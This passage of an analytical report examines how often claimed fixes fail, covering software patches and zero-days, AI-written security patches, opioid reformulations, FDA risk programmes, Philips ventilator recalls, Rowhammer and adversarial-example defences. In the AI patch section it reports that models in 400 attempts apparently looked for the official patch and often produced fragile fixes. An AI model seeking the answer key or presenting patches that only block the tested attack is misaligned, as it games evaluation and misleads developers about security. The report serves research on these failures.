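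Qi and colleagues, however, included quick corrections. Of the 518 incomplete fixes for which they give the time between the first and last patch, 336 were corrected in less than a day. An incomplete fix that is corrected within a day, before most users have installed it, is a much smaller failure than one that leaves the hole open for half a year. If they had excluded same-day corrections, as Li and Paxson did, their rate of incomplete fixes would have been around 1 percent.

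Two Linux patches show how small the mistakes can be. One rejected any number above a set maximum, but the program could misread a very large number as negative and let it through. Developers took 18 days to correct this. The developer of the other patch misunderstood which results from a checking function meant success, so the patch refused most valid names for network devices and gave attackers a new way to disrupt the system.

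### Attacks on flaws that resembled old ones

A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before a patch is publicly available. Google has kept a list of known zero-days since 2014, and its researchers have checked how many closely resembled previously reported flaws. In 2020, 6 of 24 did, according to Stone. Stone (2022) reported at a security conference that at least 9 of the 18 zero-days found in 2022 by June 15 were variants of flaws that developers had already patched. *The ups and downs of 0-days* (Stone, 2023) gives the final figure for that year as 17 of 41, or 41 percent. These figures are shares of zero-days rather than of patches, so they do not conflict with a 7 percent failure rate for patches.

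For some of the 2020 attacks, attackers needed to change only a line or two of an earlier exploit. The longest series involved Internet Explorer, Microsoft's former web browser. Between December 2018 and January 2020, Google's researchers identified four exploited flaws of the same type and attributed all four attacks to one group. Microsoft's patch for the second flaw did not work at all, and the code that demonstrated the problem still ran after the update. A patch in November 2019 fixed the second flaw and closed a related route, but attackers were using another variant by January. Microsoft patched that variant, then had to patch another in April.

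In November 2019, Google patched a flaw in its Chrome browser but missed one way to reach it. The replacement patch closed that route but introduced a new vulnerability. Developers of WebKit, the software inside Apple's Safari browser, successfully fixed a flaw in 2013 but accidentally undid the fix in 2016. Attackers were exploiting the flaw in 2022.

A variant does not always mean that a fix failed, though. One of the six cases from 2020 was in Apple software that shared a distant ancestor with Microsoft's. Someone had reported a similar flaw to Microsoft in 2014, but Stone notes that Apple could not necessarily have been expected to pick up the fix. Stone also doubts that attackers ever used the Firefox flaw on the list, although Firefox's maker, Mozilla, had marked it as exploited. If the Apple case were not counted as a failed fix and the Firefox flaw were removed from the list, the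 2020 figure would fall from 25 percent to 17 percent (4 of 23). Google can count only the attacks that somebody detects, and defenders who already know a flaw may find its relatives more easily, which would make variants look more common than they are.

Stone concluded that more thorough patches and tests could have prevented at least half of the zero-days in early 2022. They might have prevented those particular attacks, but a determined group might have found a different flaw. Stone also makes the more modest claim that a complete fix forces attackers to start again and put more resources into the next attempt.

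There is no comparable figure for the past two years. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, but did not give the share that were variants. Incomplete patches remain a problem. Proofpoint, a security company, describes a Windows flaw from 2026 that existed because an earlier patch was incomplete and that attackers exploited as a zero-day.

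In 2022 a spokesman for the Zero Day Initiative, a programme at the security company Trend Micro that buys reports of flaws from researchers, told SecurityWeek that between 10 and 20 percent of the bugs it bought came from bad patches. Researchers choose which bugs to look for and sell, so this isn't a failure rate for patches either. The programme normally gives a company 120 days to repair a flaw before publishing it, but it introduced shorter deadlines of 30, 60 or 90 days for cases where the first patch was faulty, depending on how dangerous the flaw is and how much protection the patch gives (Gorenc, 2022, *New Disclosure Timelines for Bugs Resulting from Incomplete Patches*).

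### Microsoft's SharePoint patch

SharePoint is Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents within an organisation. In May 2025, a researcher from the Vietnamese telecoms company Viettel won $100,000 for demonstrating a flaw in it at Trend Micro's hacking contest in Berlin. Companies whose products fail at such contests receive the details so that they can prepare a patch. Microsoft's patch did not effectively fix the flaw, according to the Reuters report *Microsoft knew of SharePoint security flaw but failed to effectively patch it* (Pearson, 2025).

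On July 8, Microsoft listed the SharePoint flaw as critical and released patches for it. The following week, researchers at the security company Code White wrote that they had reproduced the contest attack, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Patches SharePoint Flaws as Hackers Rush to Exploit Them* (2025). About ten days after the patch, security companies noticed a surge of attacks on SharePoint servers.

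Microsoft published a warning on July 19 and revised it at least six times over the next four days. Microsoft's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025) acknowledges that attackers were exploiting vulnerabilities "partially addressed by the July Security Update". Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero Day* (2025) reports that Microsoft issued an emergency update on July 20. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency described the new flaw as a variant of one Microsoft had patched earlier that month. The update for the 2016 edition did not arrive until late on July 21. On July 22, a Microsoft spokesperson confirmed to Reuters that the first solution had not worked and said that the later patches had resolved the problem.

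By then the attackers had targeted about 100 organisations in a single weekend. Bloomberg News reported that they had breached the agency that maintains the US nuclear weapons stockpile, though no classified information was known to be lost. Pearson cites two internet scans that found between 8,000 and just over 9,000 potentially exposed servers. Trend Micro said that "patches will occasionally fail" and that this had happened with SharePoint before.

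Microsoft has said that its first patch was an incomplete fix, but how much of the harm resulted from that is less certain. Security Boulevard reports that the company Check Point dated the earliest attacks to July 7, the day before the first patch. A perfect patch would not have prevented those attacks, but it would have protected customers who installed it promptly from the much larger wave that began around July 18.

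Microsoft made a stronger claim the second time, stating that the new updates "fully protect" customers on supported versions. In the same notice, it said it was critical for customers to replace certain cryptographic keys after updating, and it recommended two further security tools. A customer who read only the sentence about full protection could have installed the update without replacing the keys.

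None of the open-source counts would have included this failure, because outsiders can't inspect SharePoint's development history. Microsoft also gave the newly exploited flaws their own catalogue numbers, so a search for several patches under one number would have missed it too.

### Patches that AI models write

Developers now ask AI models to write patches as well as to look for flaws. In August 2026 the password-manager company 1Password published *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities*, a test of OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The test covered six recently disclosed flaws in open-source software, including Linux and the Chrome browser. 1Password chose recent flaws so that the models were unlikely to have seen the real fixes during training.

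Each model made 540 attempts at each flaw, with varying tools and instructions. Some instructions included deliberately wrong information about the cause or the repair. The researchers discarded 400 attempts in which a model appeared to look for the official patch, leaving 6,080.

| Result | Share of the 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else important | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
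| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

*1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the models fixed the flaw in 50.4 percent of attempts without guidance, 65 percent with accurate guidance and 15.2 percent with wrong guidance. Wrong guidance lowered the rate more than accurate guidance raised it, and the models often followed wrong instructions even when their own test runs contradicted them. The researchers had expected more than 67 percent to fall in the top row. Even with carefully checked guidance, the share of clean fixes reached only 31 percent.

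More than a third of the patches that did fix the flaw were fragile. One program had a dangerous component that evaluated any expression a user typed. The proper repair was to replace it with a restricted one, but both models often filtered out certain characters before the text reached it instead. Those patches would stop the known attack, but another input might still get through.

The 53.9 percent and Li and Paxson's 7 percent cover different kinds of patches, so comparing them does not show that AI models are eight times worse than people. 1Password picked flaws whose repair needed changes in several places, while 59 percent of the human security patches in Li and Paxson's study changed a single function, or self-contained block of code. The AI patches were also drafts that no maintainer had reviewed or told users had solved the problem, and nobody has counted how many first drafts by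 human programmers are wrong. The 6,080 attempts concern only six flaws, and the results varied a lot from one flaw to another.

1Password sells security products, so it has some interest in the subject, but it released all the patches and its testing software for others to check. Critics told the company that its limits on cost and tools may have held the models back. Anthropic responded that developers can now generate patches faster than they can verify them, and should do so by running the patched program instead of just reading the code. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* adds that the test left out newer and stronger models, such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. So the figures are already a poor guide to what the best systems can do.

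AI systems have done much better elsewhere. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, they had to find and repair flaws on their own. *SoK* (2026), a review of the competition, reports patch accuracies of 79.2, 83.8 and 100 percent for three of the systems. The review attributes the 100 percent partly to strict filtering, since that system ran a stream of test inputs through each patched program for five minutes before accepting the patch. The system may also have faced an easier mix of flaws.

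*PatchIsland* (2026) tested another AI repair system. Its patches were correct in 27 of 28 cases for flaws that the designers of the test problems had intended, but in only 4 of 14 cases for accidental flaws, although all 14 patches had looked plausible. The second group is small, but accidental flaws are the kind that developers have to deal with in practice.

A patch can seem to work because it blocks the one attack its author tested. *P2Patch* (2026), a research system, tests AI-written patches further. Once a patch has blocked the original attack, a second AI program searches for another way to trigger the same flaw, and a bypass counts only if it works when run. The second program found a bypass in 41 of 101 runs, and more than one in 15 of those, so a developer who relied on the original test would have accepted all 41 faulty patches.

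Checking what a patched program does with harmless input can also expose some of these failures. *PatchBench* (2026), a set of repair tasks for AI systems, includes such a check. When the researchers switched it off, the systems' apparent success rate rose by an average of 8.1 percentage points. They read the 18 patches by Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, that had failed only this check, and found that none had fixed the vulnerability.

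## Drugs and medical devices: what regulators' follow-up found

It takes several years to check whether a new pill or a repaired breathing machine is safer, because the harm depends on how thousands of people use the product over that time. By contrast, a programmer can test a software patch in minutes by rerunning the old attack. Regulators often approve changes to drugs and devices on limited evidence and have the maker study what happens next. In a few American cases, researchers have followed a safety claim about a drug or device for a decade.

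### OxyContin's slow-release tablet

OxyContin is a brand of oxycodone, an opioid painkiller with about the same potential for abuse as morphine. Purdue Pharma introduced it in 1996. Each tablet releases its dose over 12 hours, so patients take two a day instead of a short-acting pill every six hours.

Purdue's market researchers held focus groups with 40 doctors in early 1995, and some of the doctors saw the potential for abuse as the new drug's main drawback. That December, the FDA approved a more reassuring label, according to which delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". People who misuse opioids usually want a fast rush, which a slow-release tablet does not give if swallowed whole. In 2002, the FDA testified that it had considered the record of other slow-release opioids and had not predicted widespread abuse.

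The *Agreed Statement of Facts* (2007) in the federal criminal case against the Purdue Frederick Company, which made and distributed OxyContin, shows that Purdue had no clinical evidence for the claim that the drug was less addictive or less open to abuse than other painkillers. An FDA medical reviewer had written in 1995, "I would not allow a 'better' claim." The slow release also depended on the tablet staying in one piece, and Purdue's own study found that a drug user could extract about 68 percent of the oxycodone from a crushed tablet.

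Some sales representatives made claims that went well beyond the label. They told doctors that OxyContin caused less euphoria than short-acting opioids and that doctors could use it to "weed out" addicts. During training at headquarters, some new representatives drew their own graphs of drug levels in the blood, which falsely showed a smooth line for OxyContin and sharp swings for competing drugs. Purdue earned about $2.8 billion from OxyContin between January 1996 and June 2001.

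By March 2000, staff in several parts of Purdue had received reports of abuse and illegal resale. That November, the company changed the sentence on the label to say that delayed absorption reduced abuse liability "when used properly for the management of pain". Crushing a tablet to inject it is not proper use, so the new claim did not cover the behaviour people were worried about, and almost no evidence of abuse could have disproved it.

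The July 2001 label dropped the sentence and added a boxed warning, the most prominent kind the FDA requires. Purdue Pharma's *Important Drug Warning* (2001), a letter to doctors, attributed the change to reports of misuse from various parts of the country and compared the drug's abuse liability to morphine's.

In May 2007, the Purdue Frederick Company and three current or former executives pleaded guilty to misbranding OxyContin. They agreed to pay a total of $634.5 million, according to the US Attorney's Office for the Western District of Virginia's *The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc. and Top Executives Plead Guilty* (2007). The company admitted that some supervisors and employees had promoted the drug as less addictive "with the intent to defraud or mislead". The executives did not admit that they had known everything the company admitted. The law allowed them to be convicted of a lesser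 offence without proof that they knew about the misbranding, because they had the authority to prevent it.

Purdue has a partial defence on the label itself. Purdue Pharma (2017) cited testimony from Robert Reder, the employee who had discussed the label with the FDA. As best he could recall, the agency had added the sentence without the company asking for it. If so, the regulator was responsible for at least part of the claim. The word "believed" also marked the claim as an opinion, not a test result. Neither point excuses what representatives told doctors, which was the basis of the guilty plea.

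### The tablet made hard to crush

In its second attempt, Purdue reformulated the tablet with polyethylene oxide, a polymer that makes it harder to crush and turns it into a gel when wet. The FDA approved the new version in April 2010, and in August Purdue stopped shipping the old one to pharmacies.

The FDA had turned down an earlier application for the reformulated OxyContin. Wolfe (2020), a doctor at the campaign group Public Citizen, quotes the agency's reasons in the testimony *Reformulated Oxycontin Creating Public Health Problems*. The studies were poor, and Purdue planned to keep selling its 60 and 80 milligram tablets in the old form under the same name, which could have led doctors to think the old tablets were safer too. The agency's advisers also warned before approval that the new tablet would not protect anyone who swallowed too many. The FDA made Purdue study whether abuse,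 addiction, overdoses and deaths fell.

In April 2013, before the evidence was complete, the FDA allowed Purdue to state on the label of its reformulated OxyContin that the tablet's properties "are expected to make abuse via injection difficult" and to reduce snorting. The agency also ruled that the old version's benefits no longer outweighed its risks. It therefore would not accept generic copies of the old version, which also protected Purdue from cheaper competition.

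People did misuse OxyContin less after the change. In a national household survey, the share reporting misuse fell by about 40 percent between 2010 and 2014. In September 2020, ten years after the new tablet went on sale, the FDA brought Purdue's four required studies to outside advisers. MDedge, a medical news site, reported the results, and Wolfe's testimony lists the agency's conclusions.

| Study | Result reported | FDA's conclusion |
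|---|---|---|
| 66,897 assessments of people in or entering addiction care | Up to 52% less injecting and snorting of OxyContin, relative to other opioids | Non-oral abuse fell, but the evidence on total abuse was not compelling |
| 308,465 calls to poison centres | Up to 28% fewer calls about intentional OxyContin exposure | The fall may reflect wider trends |
| 63,528 people entering treatment | Up to 27% less OxyContin abuse, relative to other opioids | Mixed and not compelling |
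| Insurance records of 297,836 OxyContin patients and 659,673 on other opioids | No evidence of an effect on overdoses | No demonstrated reduction in overdose risk overall |

The advisers voted 20 to 7, with one abstention, that the new tablet had meaningfully reduced snorting and injecting. Only two voted that it had reduced overall abuse of OxyContin, and only one that it had reduced overdoses. Few of those who voted yes on the first question thought the evidence was better than moderate. The new, harder tablet had arrived just as police were closing "pill mills", clinics that sold opioid prescriptions freely, and as more treatment centres were opening. Either change could have reduced abuse on its own.

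Purdue argued that overdoses had fallen among patients who took OxyContin and no other opioid. According to Bloomberg News' *Reformulated OxyContin's benefit against abuse remains unclear a decade later* (2020), FDA staff agreed but noted that few patients took OxyContin alone.

Whether the second claim failed depends on how one reads it. The label said the product would reduce injecting and snorting, and the best evidence supports that. A doctor who read "abuse-deterrent" to mean "less addictive" would have been wrong, and one adviser warned that such products could give doctors "a false sense of security". Some advisers thought "abuse deterrent" carried a stigma and preferred "crush resistant", which would also have been closer to what the studies found.

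### The shift to heroin

The required studies mostly looked at abuse of OxyContin, so they could not show whether people who stopped abusing it had stopped misusing opioids or had switched to another drug. Heroin deaths in the United States had been fairly steady for a decade but more than tripled between 2010 and 2014.

Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, tested whether the new tablet had caused part of that rise. The tablet reached every state at once, leaving none without it for comparison, so the economists compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been beforehand. Rates ranged from 0.26 percent of people in Illinois to 1.15 percent in Rhode Island. If the new tablet drove people to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where misuse had been most common.

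They did. Before 2010, OxyContin misuse and heroin deaths were almost unrelated across states, with a correlation of 0.019. The gap between high-misuse and low-misuse states opened in 2011, the first full year of the new tablet, and kept growing. The main estimate has two parts:

1. For each extra percentage point of misuse before the change, misuse fell by a further 0.8 percentage points afterwards.
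2. For each extra percentage point of misuse before the change, there were about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people in 2013.

Dividing the second figure by the first gives about 3.1 extra heroin deaths per 100,000 people for each percentage-point drop in misuse. A full point is a very large drop, since misuse started at only 1.15 percent even in the worst-affected state.

The national heroin death rate rose by 101 percent between 2010 and 2013. Alpert and her colleagues calculate that it would have risen by only 21 percent without the new tablet, which would make the tablet responsible for as much as 80 percent of the growth. This is their least secure result, because they had to project what would have happened in a state with no OxyContin misuse, and no such state existed.

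The link between OxyContin misuse and heroin deaths is better supported. It held when the economists excluded Florida, which had the most dramatic crackdown on pill mills, and also when they excluded Kentucky and West Virginia, where many of Florida's pills reportedly ended up. If broader opioid policies were to blame, misuse of painkillers in general should have predicted the rise in heroin deaths, but it did not. Heroin prices and unemployment did not follow the pattern either. In an earlier survey of 153 OxyContin users, a third said they had replaced it with other drugs, and 70 percent of that group had moved to heroin. Only 3 percent of those surveyed had stopped abusing drugs.

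Other researchers have objected that heroin use began rising before 2010, so the new tablet cannot have been the main cause. Alpert and her colleagues also found a slight rise in deaths from 2007, but they argue that it does not explain the much sharper rise that began in 2010. A second team of economists, William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power, found a similar pattern. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they wrote that roughly one heroin death replaced each death from other opioids.

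Alpert's team found no detectable change in total overdose deaths by 2013, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate rise or fall. Alpert told the American Economic Association that the new tablet might still help in the long run, because fewer people would start misusing OxyContin. *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (Powell and Pacula, 2021) extended the analysis to 2017 and found the opposite up to that point. States with more OxyContin misuse before 2010 had larger increases in total overdose rates and in deaths involving cocaine and fentanyl, a much stronger synthetic opioid. Powell and Pacula argue that the new customers helped illegal drug markets grow, and that those markets then moved on to more dangerous products.

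If these findings are correct, a fix that did what its label promised contributed to more deaths than it prevented. The size of the effect is uncertain because, as years pass, it becomes harder to separate one cause from other changes in the drug market.

### Opana ER

In 2012, Endo Pharmaceuticals began selling a harder-to-crush version of Opana ER, its slow-release form of the opioid painkiller oxymorphone. Endo wanted the FDA to recognise the new version as safer than the original. The agency refused in 2013, because people could still prepare the new tablet for injection and early data suggested that a larger share of abusers might be doing so.

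Later evidence confirmed that concern. Many people who had snorted the old tablet injected the new one. In 2015, health officials traced an HIV outbreak in Scott County, Indiana, to shared needles. The outbreak infected about 180 people, most of whom had injected Opana ER. Doctors also linked injection of the drug to a serious blood disorder. In March 2017, FDA advisers voted 18 to 8 that the benefits of the new version no longer outweighed its risks. That June, the FDA asked Endo to withdraw the drug, the first time the agency had sought to remove an opioid from sale because of the consequences of abuse. Endo agreed in July, while maintaining that the drug was safe and effective when taken as prescribed.

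The change to Opana ER made the safety problem worse, because making the tablet harder to snort encouraged people to inject it, which is more dangerous. The new tablet only partly explains the outbreak, since needle sharing also depends on whether people can get clean needles, and Scott County had no legal needle exchange when the outbreak began. The FDA handled this case better than it handled OxyContin's first label. It declined to endorse the claim four years before the withdrawal, although it let the company keep selling the tablet during that time.

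### Programmes to manage the risks of drugs

For some drugs with serious risks, the FDA requires the manufacturer to run a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS). The simplest programmes give patients a leaflet, and others also send safety information to doctors. The strictest, for the most dangerous drugs, may require certification for doctors or pharmacies, or regular tests for patients. The FDA would not allow those drugs on the market without these restrictions, so approving one implies that the programme keeps its risk acceptable.

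The US health department's Office of Inspector General examined the FDA's reviews of 49 programmes and reported the results in *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data to Determine Whether REMS Improve Drug Safety* (2013).

| FDA reviewers' judgement | All 49 programmes | The 19 strictest |
|---|---|---|
| Met all its goals | 7 | 1 |
| Did not meet all its goals | 21 | 8 |
| Could not tell | 17 | 8 |
| Gave no judgement | 4 | 2 |

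Only 14 percent of the programmes had clearly succeeded. Among the 28 that reviewers felt able to judge, 21 (75 percent) had fallen short. A programme with several goals fell short if it missed one, and the most common problem was that patients or doctors did not know enough about the risks. The 75 percent is therefore not a failure rate for drug safety measures. Patients can take a drug safely without being able to answer survey questions about it, or answer correctly and still take it unsafely. The FDA also had concerns about the surveys, some of which were too small to support a conclusion.

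For some programmes, the auditors could compare successive reviews. Earlier reviews had identified 22 deficiencies that might weaken protection, and 19 of them remained in the latest review. Nearly half of the manufacturers' 49 assessments also lacked information that the FDA had requested, and the agency had no power to punish companies for leaving it out.

According to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Needs ‘More Streamlined’ REMS Enforcement Authority, Inspector General Says*, the Inspector General again called for stronger enforcement powers in a later report on opioid programmes. It also called for compulsory training for doctors who prescribe opioids, which the FDA opposed. Warnings can work, and cases of Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness, fell sharply after warnings led doctors and parents to stop giving aspirin to children with viral infections. But the 2013 audit shows that for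 most of the programmes it covered, the FDA either knew they were falling short or had not established that they worked.

A better-known study seems to provide the failure rate that the audit lacks. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2017) followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Of these, 71 (32 percent) later received a boxed warning, prompted an FDA safety communication or were withdrawn over safety concerns. The first such event typically came about four years after approval.

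The 32 percent figure is carefully counted and has a complete denominator, but it measures how often new problems emerge. When the FDA approves a drug, it judges that the benefits outweigh the known risks, and does not claim to have solved problems that nobody has found yet. A rare side effect may appear only after hundreds of thousands of people have taken the drug, and a warning about it is often the first attempt at a fix. Measuring how often such fixes fail would require following the 71 drugs after the warnings to see whether the harm declined. The figure is still useful for judging claims that a new product is safe in general, which are much broader than a claim to have fixed one fault.

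### Philips's breathing machines

People with sleep apnoea, who repeatedly stop breathing at night, often use a machine that blows air through a mask to keep the throat open. In June 2021, the Dutch company Philips recalled many of its sleep machines and ventilators because the polyurethane foam that muffled their noise could break down, and users might inhale black particles or harmful chemicals. The recall affected 15 million devices worldwide, according to an FDA chronology.

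Philips planned to replace the old foam with silicone foam or supply a new machine. The FDA accepted the plan for DreamStation sleep machines in August 2021, based partly on Philips's own tests. On September 1, Philips said it intended to finish in about 12 months.

The first doubt arose within weeks, when the FDA learned during an inspection of a Philips factory between August and November that the silicone foam had failed a test for the release of harmful chemicals. The failure involved one similar device sold outside the United States, while tests on American models had given acceptable results. The agency asked for further tests by an independent laboratory, and Philips says it submitted the reports in August 2022. The company also points out that baking trays and other companies' sleep machines contain silicone. A court order in April 2024 still required Philips to have an outside expert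 review its tests of the new foam.

Some repaired machines then developed faults that the original recall had not covered:

- In November 2022, Philips reported that the silicone foam in repaired Trilogy ventilators could come away from its plastic backing and block the air inlet. Some also had particles in the air path. About 20,000 repaired ventilators were involved, according to MassDevice, and Philips paused the repairs. The sleep machines did not have this problem because their foam is not glued in place.
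- In April 2023, Philips recalled 1,088 repaired DreamStations, a number reported by Sleepopolis. Some had wrong or duplicate serial numbers, so they could deliver another patient's settings or no treatment at all.
- In a separate recall of about 93 repaired DreamStations, a supplier had programmed some machines incorrectly. Sleep Review reports three injuries and no deaths.

These were regressive fixes because they introduced new faults, some more common than others. The ventilator problem was serious enough to stop the repair programme. The two DreamStation recalls covered fewer than 1,200 machines, at most about one in a thousand if Philips repaired at least a million. None of the three faults is evidence that silicone foam crumbles like the old foam.

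In January 2022, the FDA announced a recall of some Trilogy Evo ventilators, which the original recall had not covered. Philips had built them with the wrong raw material, the same type of polyurethane foam used in the devices recalled earlier.

Until April 2023, the progress reports on Philips's website listed 2.46 million "new replacement devices and repair kits". The FDA objected that this total included kits Philips had sent to its own repair centres, and that far fewer machines had reached American customers. That October, Shuren (2023), the head of the FDA's device centre, wrote in *CDRH Provides Update on Philips June 2021 Recall* that the agency "remains unsatisfied with the status of this recall".

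The remediation was planned to take 12 months and has so far taken almost five years. Philips' *Remediation progress update* (April 2026) describes work on the sleep machines as almost complete and work on the ventilators as continuing. Philips says it has dealt with 99 percent of "actionable" sleep machine registrations. That figure excludes owners who never registered, and registration in the United States and Canada closed at the end of 2024.

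Philips says its tests found the old foam unlikely to cause appreciable harm in its sleep machines. The FDA considered those tests inadequate and asked for more in October 2023. In May 2026, Philips (2026) announced that the extra tests were complete and supported its earlier findings, although tests on the ventilators were still under way. If Philips is right, the recall removed a smaller danger than many patients feared. The recall also had drawbacks, since sleep machines were on the FDA's shortage list from September 2021 to July 2023 and some patients faced significant risks if they stopped treatment.

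### Comparing the result with what would have happened anyway

Follow-up studies can reveal effects that no test of the product would. A laboratory can measure how hard a tablet is to crush, but only data on real users could show that some would switch to heroin or start sharing needles.

It is much harder to establish what would have happened without the fix. The OxyContin studies can estimate this reasonably well by comparing states, but only if the high-misuse states would otherwise have followed the same trend as the rest. Most fixes don't allow even this kind of comparison. Philips, for example, recalled the affected machines at about the same time, so researchers have no similar group of patients who kept the old foam and whose health they could track over the same years.

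Regulators could make the comparison easier by collecting data before a fix begins. The law required the FDA to evaluate at least one of its strictest drug programmes each year, but by the end of 2011 it had completed only one evaluation, for the acne drug isotretinoin, which causes severe birth defects. According to the Inspector General, FDA and industry representatives had no figures on how many people used the drug before the programme began, and could not separate the programme's effect on the drug's use from the effects of other changes.

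## Laboratory retests of defences said to work

In a laboratory, researchers can see what would have happened without a fix by running the same attack twice, once with the defence on and once with it off. Computer security researchers test other people's defences this way. They buy the product or rebuild it from its published description, learn how it works, and try to defeat it.

Testers can defeat a defence much more often when they know how it works. Suppose a company sells an email filter that blocks messages offering "free money". In a *static test*, the tester sends it a fixed list of 1,000 scam messages from last year. The filter stops 990, and the company announces that it blocks 99 percent of scams. In an *adaptive test*, the tester finds out which phrases the filter blocks, rewrites the messages to offer "a complimentary payment", then rewrites any that are still blocked. Perhaps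 950 of the 1,000 now get through. Both results are accurate, but only the adaptive test shows what a determined scammer could do.

Adaptive testing is based on the rule that a defender should assume the attacker knows the system's design. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, cite an 1883 work by the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs for this rule. They also point out that no such test can prove a defence secure. A test can show that a claim was wrong, but a better attacker might still succeed where the tester failed.

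### Memory chips sold as free of Rowhammer

A computer's main memory, called DRAM, stores bits as small electric charges in rows of cells, one bit per cell. The charges leak away, so the computer refreshes every row, usually every 64 milliseconds. If a program accesses one row many times in quick succession, interference makes the neighbouring rows leak faster, and some of their bits can flip before the next refresh. This fault, known as Rowhammer, lets an attacker change data that belongs to another program, and researchers have used it to take control of computers and phones.

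The first large study of Rowhammer found that about 85 percent of the DDR3 memory modules it tested were vulnerable. Manufacturers responded by refreshing memory twice as often, which did not stop the attacks. For the next generation, DDR4, they adopted *target row refresh*, in which the hardware detects rows under heavy use and gives their neighbours an extra refresh.

*TRRespass* (Frigo, Vannacci and colleagues, 2020) reports that the leading memory makers at the time advertised modules as "RowHammer-free". The makers also recorded this claim in the modules themselves. Each module can store a value, readable by the computer, for how many accesses a row can withstand. In most of the 42 DDR4 modules the team tested, this value was "unlimited", which in the industry standard means free of Rowhammer.

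The team first ran a static test on 42 modules, using all the standard access patterns from earlier research, and no bits flipped. The makers had not disclosed how their protections worked, so the researchers figured that out themselves, then searched for patterns the protections missed. This time 13 of the 42 modules failed, as did 5 of 13 mobile phones. The failures included modules from Samsung, Micron and Hynix, which together supplied more than 95 percent of the market.

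The underlying fault had also worsened. With the protection turned off, some of the newer chips flipped bits after 45,000 accesses to a row, compared with about 139,000 for DDR3. Frigo and colleagues also found that a separate protection, built into processors, was mostly inactive on DDR4 systems. The researchers presume that manufacturers thought it unnecessary once memory makers had promised to solve the problem. If so, the claim of a solution had weakened a second safeguard, much as AECL's confidence in its software led it to leave interlocks off the Therac-25.

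The 29 modules that survived in 2020 gave reassurance only until November 2021, when The Hacker News (2021) reported a new method called Blacksmith, with a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. *BLACKSMITH*, by Jattke, van der Veen and colleagues, reports bit flips on all 40 of the DDR4 modules tested. A conference poster on *BLACKSMITH* says this was 2.6 times as many modules as the best earlier methods could affect, which implies about 15 of the 40. The older methods would have passed most of the same modules, so the higher failure rate came mainly from better testing. The poster concludes that after almost a decade of work, "we are perhaps in a worse situation than when Rowhammer was first discovered".

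Most of this work used computers with Intel processors. In *ZENHAMMER*, Jattke, Wipfli and colleagues (2024) tested two generations of AMD processors and flipped bits on 7 of 10 memory modules with one and 6 of 10 with the other. They also produced the first bit flips on a module of DDR5, the newest generation of memory.

A larger test of DDR5 followed in 2025. Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026), in *Phoenix*, found that DDR5's protections had far fewer blind spots than DDR4's, but the researchers still flipped bits on all 15 modules they tested. They took 109 seconds to gain full control of one ordinary computer with default settings. The result concerns an improved protection, so it is not another retest of the DDR4 claim. All 15 modules came from SK Hynix, according to the researchers quoted in SecurityWeek, and Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities*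 notes that they used only one AMD platform.

The next proposed fix counts accesses to every row, while existing protections track only some of them. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem*, which describes the company's part in the 2025 tests, calls this a reliable way to address Rowhammer but says current DDR5 systems do not support it. Cojocar and Leong (2026), both Intel employees, are more cautious in *Rowhammer*. They expect new attacks to emerge and write that the problem is "unlikely to be solved completely".

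Cojocar and Leong also argue that the older protections did not fail, because engineers should see each one as one layer among several. That is reasonable advice, and Google agrees that the protections make attacks harder. But customers who read "RowHammer-free" had been promised much more than partial protection.

### Image classifiers

Machine learning researchers have retested many more kinds of defence. Some of the earliest were for image classifiers, programs that learn to name what a picture shows. An attacker can change the pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the classifier gives the wrong name. The altered picture is called an *adversarial example*.

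Some early defences used detectors to flag altered pictures. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner retested ten of these in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) and defeated all ten.

The following year, Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. These were all the accepted defences that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the classifier but offered no mathematical proof. The researchers broke six completely and weakened a seventh.

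All seven had done well in their developers' own tests because of how those tests searched for a damaging change. Trying every possible picture would take far too long, so a test program calculates a *gradient*, which shows the direction in which to change each pixel slightly to push the classifier towards a wrong answer, and how strong the effect would be. The program adjusts the pixels accordingly, recalculates the gradient and repeats.

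A defence can disrupt this search without making the classifier any more reliable. Some of the seven defences altered each picture at random, so the gradient kept changing. Others processed the picture in abrupt steps that left no useful gradient to follow. As a result, the developers' search programs stopped early, and the developers concluded that there were no damaging changes to find. Athalye and his colleagues used searches that did not rely on the misleading gradients and found damaging changes that the developers had missed.

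The other two defences performed as their developers had said. Both trained the classifier on altered pictures as well as normal ones, a method called *adversarial training*. The stronger version, by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, kept generating new altered pictures during training, each aimed at the classifier's current weaknesses. According to Nasr and colleagues, only this kind of adversarial training has given meaningful protection, and only against the types of change used in training. Training on a fixed set of attacks fails quickly once the attacker adapts.

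Even Madry's classifier correctly labelled only a little under half of the pictures altered to fool it in a standard test on small colour photographs. Its developers had measured its performance accurately, but the problem remained unsolved.

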